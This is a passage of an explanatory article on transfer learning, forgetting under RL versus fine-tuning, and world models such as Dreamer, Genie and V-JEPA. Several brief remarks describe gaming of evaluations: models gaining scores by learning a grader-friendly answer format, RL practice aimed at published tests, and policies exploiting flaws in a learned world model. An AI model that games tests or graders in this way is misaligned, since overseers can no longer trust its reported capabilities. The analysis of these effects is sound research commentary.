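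The same study had more success with behaviour. The researchers let a model reach a conclusion through a series of questions, then trained a low-rank adapter to make it act on that conclusion. The model then did as well as when the conclusion was in its input, and its reasoning was unharmed. This method retains one lesson, whereas a person in a new job has to keep adding many lessons to the same brain.

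## When training on one task helps, or harms, another

Training a model on one task can make it better or worse at others. To measure this, researchers test a model on task B, train it on task A and test it on B again. A rise in the score on B shows positive transfer, and a fall shows negative transfer. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found both in one small model. Training it on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%, but training it on algebra lowered its score on ARC grid puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

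Training on task A can make task B easier to learn without immediately improving performance on B, so testing a model on B just before and after that training can miss the benefit. Someone who speaks Spanish may fail a first test in Italian but then need far fewer lessons than someone who speaks only Korean. Researchers measure this benefit by comparing how much data on B a model needs with and without earlier training on A.

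### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving for models that moved from English text to Python code. They pretrained some transformers on text and fine-tuned them on Python, and trained others of the same sizes on Python alone. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that a model without pretraining needs to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, it followed the formula

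D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, gives 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had seen. The formula is a smooth fit to many runs, and Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 off their chart for this particular case.

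The benefit of pretraining shrinks as the amount of Python data grows. With 30 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, the formula gives a factor of about 11. Pretraining on more closely related data helps more, though the improvement was smaller than Hernandez's team expected. When other programming languages made up half of the pretraining data, the factor at 300,000 characters of Python was about 1,800.

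With enough Python to train on, models with a million parameters ended up worse if they had been pretrained than if they had trained only on Python. The pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining may have left the weights hard to change. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it.

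The law is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only one target language and no reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models loss directly as a function of the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning, instead of using effective data.

### Catastrophic forgetting and two ways to fine-tune

Catastrophic forgetting is negative transfer severe enough to destroy skills a model already had. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measure it using the gain in accuracy on the new task and the average drop on a set of other tasks.

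How much a model forgets depends partly on how developers fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program raises the probability of answers that a person or another model has written. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses the model's own attempts instead:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 16.
2. A checking program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
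3. The training program subtracts the average score from each score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The usual method, GRPO, also divides by the spread of the scores.
4. The program then adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

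### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers often train models on mathematics because the answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 open models to see whether this training also improved other skills. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, but models fine-tuned on worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

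Those models also differed in size, design and data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model and trained another with RL on the same problems. Each score in the table is an average over four tests, in percent.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
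| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Huan's team summarises such results with a Transferability Index:

index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

A positive index means positive transfer, but its size can be misleading. A third copy, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, scored only 32.3% in mathematics, yet its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the RL copy. Its index was inflated because the calculation divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small. Both figures also depend heavily on one planning test, ACPBench, on which the model scored 10.7% before training and 65% to 69% afterwards. Without that test, the published scores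 give an index of about −25 for the third copy and 15 for the RL copy.

Most of the 55-point gain on ACPBench in the earlier study probably came from the model learning to answer in a form that the grader accepted. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) tested the same base model with a different procedure. It scored 54.3% before RL on mathematics and 66.1% after, a gain of 11.8 points.

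Some apparent forgetting may have a similar cause. In the Berkeley experiments, two models fine-tuned on worked solutions scored 0.0% on a test with only "yes" or "no" answers, although random guessing would get many of them right. The models had probably stopped answering in the required form. This is a failure for users, but it doesn't show that the models lost the underlying knowledge.

### Which subjects gain from others

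In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (June 2025) compared six subjects using Guru, their collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time.

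Training on other subjects improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science. It barely helped with logic, simulation and tables, where the models needed training on the subject itself. Even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped much more on the easy tests than on the hard ones.

A model can be good at mathematics and still fail at logic puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 89.8% on the mathematics test MATH500 but only 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. The Guru team's model of the same size, trained on all six subjects, scored 86.0% on MATH500 and 45.2% on the puzzles.

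Training on all six subjects together caused little interference. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each did about as well in each subject as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. However, narrowing the mix of problems could lower scores in other subjects. When the team kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

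*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers trained it with RL on 5,000 problems from one subject and recorded the change in its scores on four tests, in percentage points. The logic problems involve islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
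|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics barely improved logic. The scores in the science column are less impressive than they look. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the model began at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. Much of that gain must come from giving readable answers more often.

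The order of subjects mattered too. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. A model trained on science, mathematics and then logic scored only 63.8% on logic, although logic came last, compared with 95.4% when all three subjects were mixed together. Developers who add skills one after another may therefore get a worse model from the same data.

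Both teams suspect that pretraining explains why models improve so easily in some subjects. If a model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics, almost any practice in reasoning may help it use what it has already learned, but a model that has rarely seen a type of logic puzzle has to learn the skill. This is plausible, but neither team measured how often each subject appeared in the pretraining data, and both used Qwen models. When Stojanovski's team trained models from two families on computer-generated mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a standard test rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but the score of a Llama model of the same size rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

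### Why RL usually forgets less

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and tested how this affected their other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning consistently caused more forgetting than RL. Making smaller changes to the weights at each step reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data.

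They traced the difference to whether the model trains on its own current answers. Many RL methods also penalize moving away from the original model, but removing that penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Correct answers that the model had written before training began weren't enough, because they no longer matched the model as it changed. When the researchers had the model write a fresh set at the start of each pass, supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting.

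Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why this should help. A task usually has many correct answers. RL strengthens correct answers that the model already tends to give, whereas someone else's answers can pull it towards a distant way of being right. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, and q(y) is the new model's. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the original gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model reverses them, the divergence is 1.76, though both models are always right.

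In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits, then trained further on digits alone. In this further training it only had to get odd or even right, so for a picture of a 4 it could answer with any even digit. The further its answers about digits moved from the original ones, the more it forgot about clothes. KL divergence, which measures this shift, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in experiments with language models.

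Shenfeld's team then used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on the set of correct labels closest to its original answers. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. This is strong evidence that staying close to the original network matters more than using RL, at least in a task simple enough for researchers to calculate the closest correct answers.

Training methods that cause less forgetting can take longer to teach a new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to answer science questions, RL preserved more of the internal circuits behind its older skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

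### When a strategy carries over

RL does not always preserve old skills. In October 2026 the Berkeley team used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests and Gemma on only 4. On a software tool-use test, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics caused wider losses, making Gemma worse on all 14 tests and Qwen worse on 10. But Qwen scored 63.0% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning, compared with 33.1% after RL, so fine-tuning was sometimes the better way to learn the target subject.

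The team's explanation is that RL mostly changes how often a model chooses each of the strategies it already has. Suppose a model meets a new problem and picks strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and only B works. If practice in mathematics has favoured B and C at the expense of A, the chance of picking B rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If it has favoured A and C, the chance falls to zero. In the team's simplified mathematical model, the general rule is

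chance of a working strategy after RL = P(favoured and works) ÷ P(favoured)

where both probabilities are those of the original model. One set of mathematics problems can therefore help one model and harm another, because the two start with different habits.

In one example of such a change, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls through a software tool. The original model made one correct request and stopped. After RL, the model made the same request, but then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated it, so the grader marked the response wrong.

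The researchers also used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question, across up to 16 attempts, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. About 13% of the new solutions used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts, though a larger sample might have included it.

Narrowing a model's choice of strategies can leave it unable to solve some problems. RL raised Qwen's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 and the trained one solved 25. RL had the opposite effect on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, raising the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 out of 100. The AIME difference is only two problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. There is better support for the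 wider finding that whether RL helps on a new task depends on the combination of model, training problems and task.

### Do people transfer better?

In November 2025, Sutskever claimed that models generalise far worse than people. He was trying to explain to Patel why models do very well on hard tests yet make strange mistakes at work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first. Sutskever suggests that companies choose RL practice with the published tests in mind, which raises scores without improving much else. The model then resembles the student with 10,000 hours of competition practice, because its developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations for more practice.

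Open-Reasoner-Zero's results fit that description well. Patel thought companies could either keep adding kinds of practice or find a method that learns more from each. They have mostly done the first, and in *The data black hole at the center of AI* Patel uses the market for expert data as evidence of how little training on one task helps with another. Mercor and Surge, which recruit experts to produce training data, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic merger documents and for consultants to write market research. The hundreds of experts hired for each skill also write marking schemes, and by Patel's account the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

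The way RL works explains part of this demand. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so experts may have to provide examples before RL can start. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. However, job advertisements don't show how badly a model would do without the work companies buy.

One reply to Sutskever is that people are specialists too. He grants much of this, saying that a human being "is not an AGI" because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. Psychologists have also found little transfer between distant skills in people. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that people who practised judging the areas of rectangles carried only part of their improvement over to other shapes. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed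 studies of training in chess, music and working memory, and found that the better-designed ones showed little or no benefit to general mental ability or schoolwork.

By that standard, it is no surprise that a model trained on mathematics can't solve zebra puzzles. But Sutskever's comparison is mainly about how easily a learner picks up the next skill. Chess practice won't teach anyone physics, yet a chess player can learn physics from a textbook and a few hundred exercises. Most of the RL studies measure only the immediate effect on other tests, so they provide little evidence about how easily a model learns the next skill.

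Yang and colleagues' experiments with training order come closer, because the model trained on the same 5,000 problems with or without an earlier subject. Training on mathematics beforehand raised the final science score from 38.3% to 40.8%, but training on science beforehand lowered the final logic score from 88.1% to 80.5%. Earlier training gave this small model little or no advantage in learning the next subject through weight updates. None of these studies tested people on the same sequence of lessons, so they can't show how large the human advantage is.

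Sutskever's claim is now more plausible for skills that developers have to train into the weights than for learning without weight changes. By late 2026, the best models needed about as few moves as people to learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without such changes.

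## Learning a model of the world and practising inside it

In the reinforcement learning described so far, a model learns only from attempts it has actually made. That works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can run and check thousands of attempts cheaply. A robot can make only one attempt at a time, and a bad one may break something. Model-based RL reduces the number of real attempts by giving the agent, the system that acts, a world model to practise in. It works as a loop:

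1. The agent acts in the real environment, and a program records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed.
2. The program trains a world model on these recordings to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and the chosen action.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again. Researchers call a sequence of such predictions imagined.
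4. The program adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions with high predicted rewards become more likely.
5. The agent acts in the real environment again, and the new recordings correct the world model where it was wrong.

Model-free RL, which includes the GRPO method for language models, leaves out steps 2 and 3. Rewards may be rare, but almost every moment provides evidence about what happens next. If a robot arm pushes a cup and gets no reward, a model-free learner finds out only that the push earned nothing, while a learner with a world model can also use how far the cup slid to help predict the results of other pushes.

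The main risk is that errors build up, because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. A policy can also learn to exploit a fault in the world model, such as a prediction that a cup will slide uphill. Short imagined sequences and regular real experience limit both problems.

### How Dreamer practises

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested this loop on more than 150 tasks with a system called DreamerV3. The system has a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic, or value function, that estimates future reward. Within the world model, an encoder compresses each image into a short code. A sequence model keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions and uses it to predict the next code. Other parts predict the reward and whether the game continues. A decoder redraws the image from the code, which forces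 the code to keep most of what was in the image.

To imagine a sequence, Dreamer uses each predicted code in place of the code of a real image. The sequences are only 16 steps long, which is 0.8 seconds of the building game Minecraft, so the critic has to estimate everything that comes later. In its simplest form, the total for one sequence is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵v₁₆

where each r is a predicted reward, v₁₆ is the critic's estimate at the end of the sequence, and γ is 0.997. (Dreamer averages this with versions that switch to the critic's estimate earlier.) Training then makes an action more likely if its total was higher than the critic had expected, and less likely if it was lower.

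Because the discount factor γ is below 1, a reward 231 steps away, or about 12 seconds in Minecraft, counts half as much as an immediate one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to collect a diamond, which is 24,000 steps, so at the start of a game the diamond counts for practically nothing. Dreamer can still learn the task because it also gets rewards for obtaining 11 items that lead up to the diamond, such as an iron pickaxe.

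Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner's team trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. No earlier system had found one without recordings of human play or a planned series of lessons. But 100 million steps is about 1,400 hours of play. The team had also made blocks easier to break, since a player normally has to hold a button down to break one.

On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two older model-free systems did after a billion steps, though Hafner and colleagues caution that the older systems were not designed to use data efficiently. On 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs and much less on learning to predict rewards, which suggests that reconstruction is the main source of its data efficiency. Larger versions of Dreamer also needed less real experience, just as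 larger language models need less text.

### Diamonds without live practice

DreamerV3 still had to play the game while it learned, and a half-trained policy can be dangerous in a robot or a car. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained a successor, Dreamer 4, entirely from recordings. OpenAI had paid people to play Minecraft and recorded 2,541 hours of video with every key press and mouse movement. Training had three phases:

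1. A transformer learned to predict the video from earlier frames and the players' actions.
2. The team fine-tuned it to predict what the players did, and when they earned rewards, for 20 separate tasks.
3. The agent practised inside the world model. The team kept the transformer fixed and changed only the parts that choose actions and estimate value.

A penalty in the third phase discouraged the agent from straying far from the players' behaviour. This penalty matters more without live practice, because the agent gets no new experience that could reveal mistakes in the world model.

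The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game, giving it an hour in each of 1,000 new worlds. They gave it the tasks in a fixed order, so it did not have to work out that mining iron requires a pickaxe. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the worlds and an iron one in 29%, but collected a diamond in only 0.7%. The best competing agent, which Hafner's team built by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

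An earlier OpenAI agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, about 100 times as much footage as Dreamer 4 used, and rarely got beyond making sticks. Imagination explains only part of Dreamer 4's advantage, because even plain imitation of the smaller set of recordings worked better than the OpenAI agent. Those recordings included the real actions, while a program had guessed the actions in the YouTube videos.

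The world model was more impressive than the diamond score. People attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. They completed five in the best earlier model, Oasis, which tended to fill in large structures after the player placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's input covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

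Most video on the internet has no record of the actions behind it, so Hafner and colleagues also tested how many hours of video with recorded actions the world model needs. They trained the model on all their video but included the actions for only part of it. They scored its predictions on a scale where 0% is the result of training with no actions and 100% is the result of training with all of them. With actions for 10 hours of video, the model scored 53% on a measure of pixel error and 75% on a measure of visual structure. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%.

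In another test, the model had action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and saw two other regions, the Nether and the End, only in unlabelled video. It still scored 76% and 80% there. A world model can therefore learn most of what it needs by watching, and then learn what the controls do from a small labelled sample. However, these tests measured the quality of predicted video, and the agent that found diamonds had all the action labels.

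### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a world model to look ahead before each move as well as to train the policy. The system picks several possible actions in the current situation and predicts what each would lead to. It drops the less promising half, makes more predictions about the rest, and repeats this until one action is left. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the actions that the search selects. The system also repeats the search on old recordings using its latest world model, so it can learn more from the same experience.

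The Atari 100k test allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. The score for each game is

(agent's score − random player's score) ÷ (person's score − random player's score)

so 1 means human level. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. (The individual scores they list give 2.68 and 1.23.) Results for seven of the games show how uneven the performance was.

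| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152.1 | 1,971.0 | 22,773.5 | 12.4 |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 16,058.3 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 2,251.0 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,974.0 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 0 |

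The system beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Without Breakout and Demon Attack, the mean of the listed scores falls from 2.68 to 1.81. Both games reward the player every few seconds for quick reactions. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who may have to search many screens before anything useful happens. A world model can't predict a reward that the agent has never come across, so practising inside the model doesn't help until the agent has found one by exploring. A person who sees a detective and a clue already has some idea of what to look for.

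Agents can also learn Atari games quickly without a world model. BBF, a model-free agent with a larger network that trains more often on its stored experience, had a mean score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92 on the same test, compared with 1.12 and 0.49 for DreamerV3. Some of the progress on this test must therefore come from training more on the same experience.

### Does imagined practice count?

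Byrnes objects to treating such results as evidence that machines now learn about as efficiently as people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that the program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the other 39,999,900 "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

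Imagined practice helps robot builders because it replaces slow, risky attempts with computing. But a comparison with people should count both real and imagined practice. On simulated movement tasks, EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 imagined states each time it plans an action, not including those from the searches it repeats on old recordings.

The usual reply is that people rehearse too. A chess player tries out moves mentally, and the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, replays recent experiences during rest. Deliberate rehearsal can't be enough, because at EfficientZero's ratio an hour of driving practice would need 32 hours of imagined driving. The reply therefore depends on unconscious rehearsal that runs much faster than real life. One reader raised this possibility with Byrnes, who found it implausible but did not explain why in detail. Nobody has measured how much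 of this rehearsal people do, so the comparison remains open.

Language models rarely train inside a learned world model. Running the code they write usually takes less compute than predicting its result, and is more accurate. World models are more useful where practising in the real world is slow, expensive or dangerous. For most physical tasks, developers have to train them on video.

### Predicting the picture

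One way to learn a world model from video is to predict the pixels of the next frame. The obvious method is to minimise each pixel's squared error, but this produces blur when several futures are possible. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, whereas guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25. By this measure, the best prediction for a ball that may roll left or right is a faint ball on each side.

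Diffusion models avoid this by producing one possible future instead of an average. In the version behind Dreamer 4, the training program mixes a real frame x₁ with random noise x₀:

x = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

Here τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean frame, and the network learns to recover the clean frame from the mixture. To generate a new frame, the network starts from noise and removes it in steps, and different noise can lead to different futures. Many diffusion models need 64 steps or more, but Dreamer 4 learned to take larger steps and needs only four, so a person can play inside it in real time.

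Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) generates worlds of almost any kind frame by frame. It turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. If the user turns away from a tree and comes back within about a minute, the tree is usually still there, although Genie 3 is not given an explicit 3D map. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather. To test whether an agent could use these worlds, DeepMind gave its SIMA agent goals to reach in them. Genie 3 received only SIMA's movements, not its goals.

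Hafner's team argues that Genie 3 is still a poor place to train agents in precise skills. It doesn't reliably simulate the exact physics of objects in contact, and its only controls are camera movements and a general "interact" button. A robot couldn't use it to learn to thread a needle, for example, because it has no separate controls for the robot's fingers.

Genie 4 opened to subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan on 18 November 2026, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). It adds sound and lets users edit a scene while they explore it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* also describes a robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation runs. The page gives no measurements of whether robots learn from this. Its listed limitations include that objects can still drift or change and that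 a session lasts only about a minute.

Other companies are building generative world models. Nvidia released its first Cosmos models in January 2025 to produce video for training robots and driverless cars. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes, and can produce up to a minute of video that follows an exact camera path. The model can also turn recordings of real places into simulations for robots.

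### Predicting a description of the picture

Yann LeCun thinks models should not predict pixels at all. He set out an alternative in 2022, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a model predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene. An embedding is a list of numbers that serves as such a description. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents a version for video with 1.2 billion parameters. Its pretraining works as follows:

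1. The program cuts a video clip into small patches, each covering a few pixels over two frames, and hides a large share of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into embeddings.
3. A predictor takes these embeddings, together with the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts an embedding for each hidden patch.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole clip. Its embeddings for the hidden patches are the correct answers.
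5. The program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted and target embeddings:

loss = average over hidden patches of |P(E(visible patches), position) − Ē(whole clip)|

where E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the target encoder. If the hidden patches cover the moment when a hand closes around a cup, the predictor can reduce the loss by predicting "hand holding cup" in numerical form. It doesn't have to get every reflection on the glaze right.

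A model trained to predict embeddings can collapse, meaning that both encoders give every patch the same embedding. The predictor can then reach zero loss by always outputting that embedding, even though it contains no information about the video. Pixel prediction doesn't have this problem, because the model can't change the pixels it has to predict.

V-JEPA uses two measures against collapse. It treats the target embeddings as fixed when calculating weight adjustments, so it can't reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. It also updates the target encoder slowly, as a moving average of the main encoder. Typically, each step sets the target weights to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main encoder's current weights.

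The V-JEPA researchers suggest that this works because the predictor learns faster than the target changes. Once the predictor is making nearly the best possible guess from the embeddings it receives, the encoder can reduce the loss further only by putting more information into them. This explains why training usually avoids collapse, but collapse is still possible, because producing the same embedding for every input would still bring the loss to zero.

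Other world models avoid constant codes in different ways. DreamerV3 has to redraw the image from its code, which it couldn't do if the code were constant. It also stops making the codes more predictable once the remaining error is small. Instead of redrawing the image, EfficientZero V2 treats the code of the real next frame as fixed and requires its codes to help predict rewards. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) requires the codes to follow a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a constant code can't do because it has no spread.

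### Planning towards a goal image

After pretraining on over a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could predict how a scene might continue, but not how a particular action would change it. Meta kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor that also receives a robot's actions, using only 62 hours of recordings from a public collection. The robot can then plan without any further training:

1. A person supplies a goal image, such as a picture of the cup on a plate.
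2. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings.
3. The program proposes many sequences of actions, and the predictor works out the embedding each one should lead to.
4. The program picks the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's.
5. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

Planning again after every action keeps errors from building up. Meta tested the system on robots in its own laboratories, where none of the training recordings had been made. The robots succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else, but someone had to break the task into steps by supplying a series of intermediate images, such as one of the robot holding the object. Meta says V-JEPA 2 predicts at only one time scale and that jobs like loading a dishwasher will need models that can also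 plan in larger steps. Dreamer, whose sequences last 0.8 seconds, has the same weakness.

V-JEPA 2 was pretrained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a child spends awake in the first four years, but it then needed less than three days of recordings to learn what a robot arm does.

### LeCun's case and the case for generating

LeCun's main argument is that much of what happens in a video is impossible to predict and doesn't matter. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a driver doesn't need to know. A model that has to generate every leaf spends much of its capacity on them, but a model that predicts embeddings can leave them out. Planning also requires predictions for many possible actions, which takes a lot of computation if each prediction is a video. One second of Genie 3's output at 1,280 by 720 contains 66 million colour values.

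Diffusion has weakened one part of the case for predicting embeddings, because generative models no longer blur uncertain futures together. The argument that predicting embeddings takes less computation is stronger. LeWAM, which plans with predicted embeddings and learns the encoder, predictor and policy together, planned 32 times faster than earlier JEPA systems. It also raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. However, Balestriero compared its planning with that of other JEPA systems, so these figures don't show an advantage over generative models.

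The best argument for generating images is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The ball in an Atari game is only a few pixels wide, but an agent can't play well if its encoder discards the ball as unimportant. DreamerV3 depends on reconstructing its inputs, which supports this argument. So does Dreamer 4, whose video-prediction network was a better starting point for imitating players than Gemma 3, although Google had trained Gemma 3 on far more data. People can also see the mistakes in generated worlds, and any agent that works from camera images can train in them. Waymo, for example, has built a simulator for its cars from Genie 3.

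In practice the two approaches overlap. Dreamer 4 predicts compressed codes rather than raw pixels, and both versions of Dreamer learn to act without decoding the imagined codes into pictures. Unlike V-JEPA's codes, however, theirs must contain enough information to redraw the scene. The dispute is therefore about how much a world model can leave out, and the answer could differ between tasks. Folding a shirt, for example, may depend on small creases that don't matter for walking across a room.

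LeCun also called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 that followed make this claim harder to defend about learning in general, but they don't refute it about the physical world, because the benchmark's games take place on a grid that changes only when the player acts.

### What the companies have shown

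LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs to develop his approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported predicting embeddings but showed that current models remain brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine with partners. The strongest published evidence for its approach still comes from LeWAM and Meta's V-JEPA 2.

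AMI's rivals have released more for people to try. Genie 4 is on sale, and World Labs released Atlas on 12 November 2026, six weeks after agreeing to join the chipmaker AMD. Both are useful for making films and games, where a world only has to look right. A robot needs a world model that correctly predicts the effects of its own actions, and the companies' demonstrations give little evidence of whether theirs can do this. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 come with measured success rates, but Dreamer 4 played Minecraft and V-JEPA 2 moved objects around a laboratory, so comparing their rates can't show which kind of prediction teaches an agent more from the same recordings.

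## Tests of physical common sense

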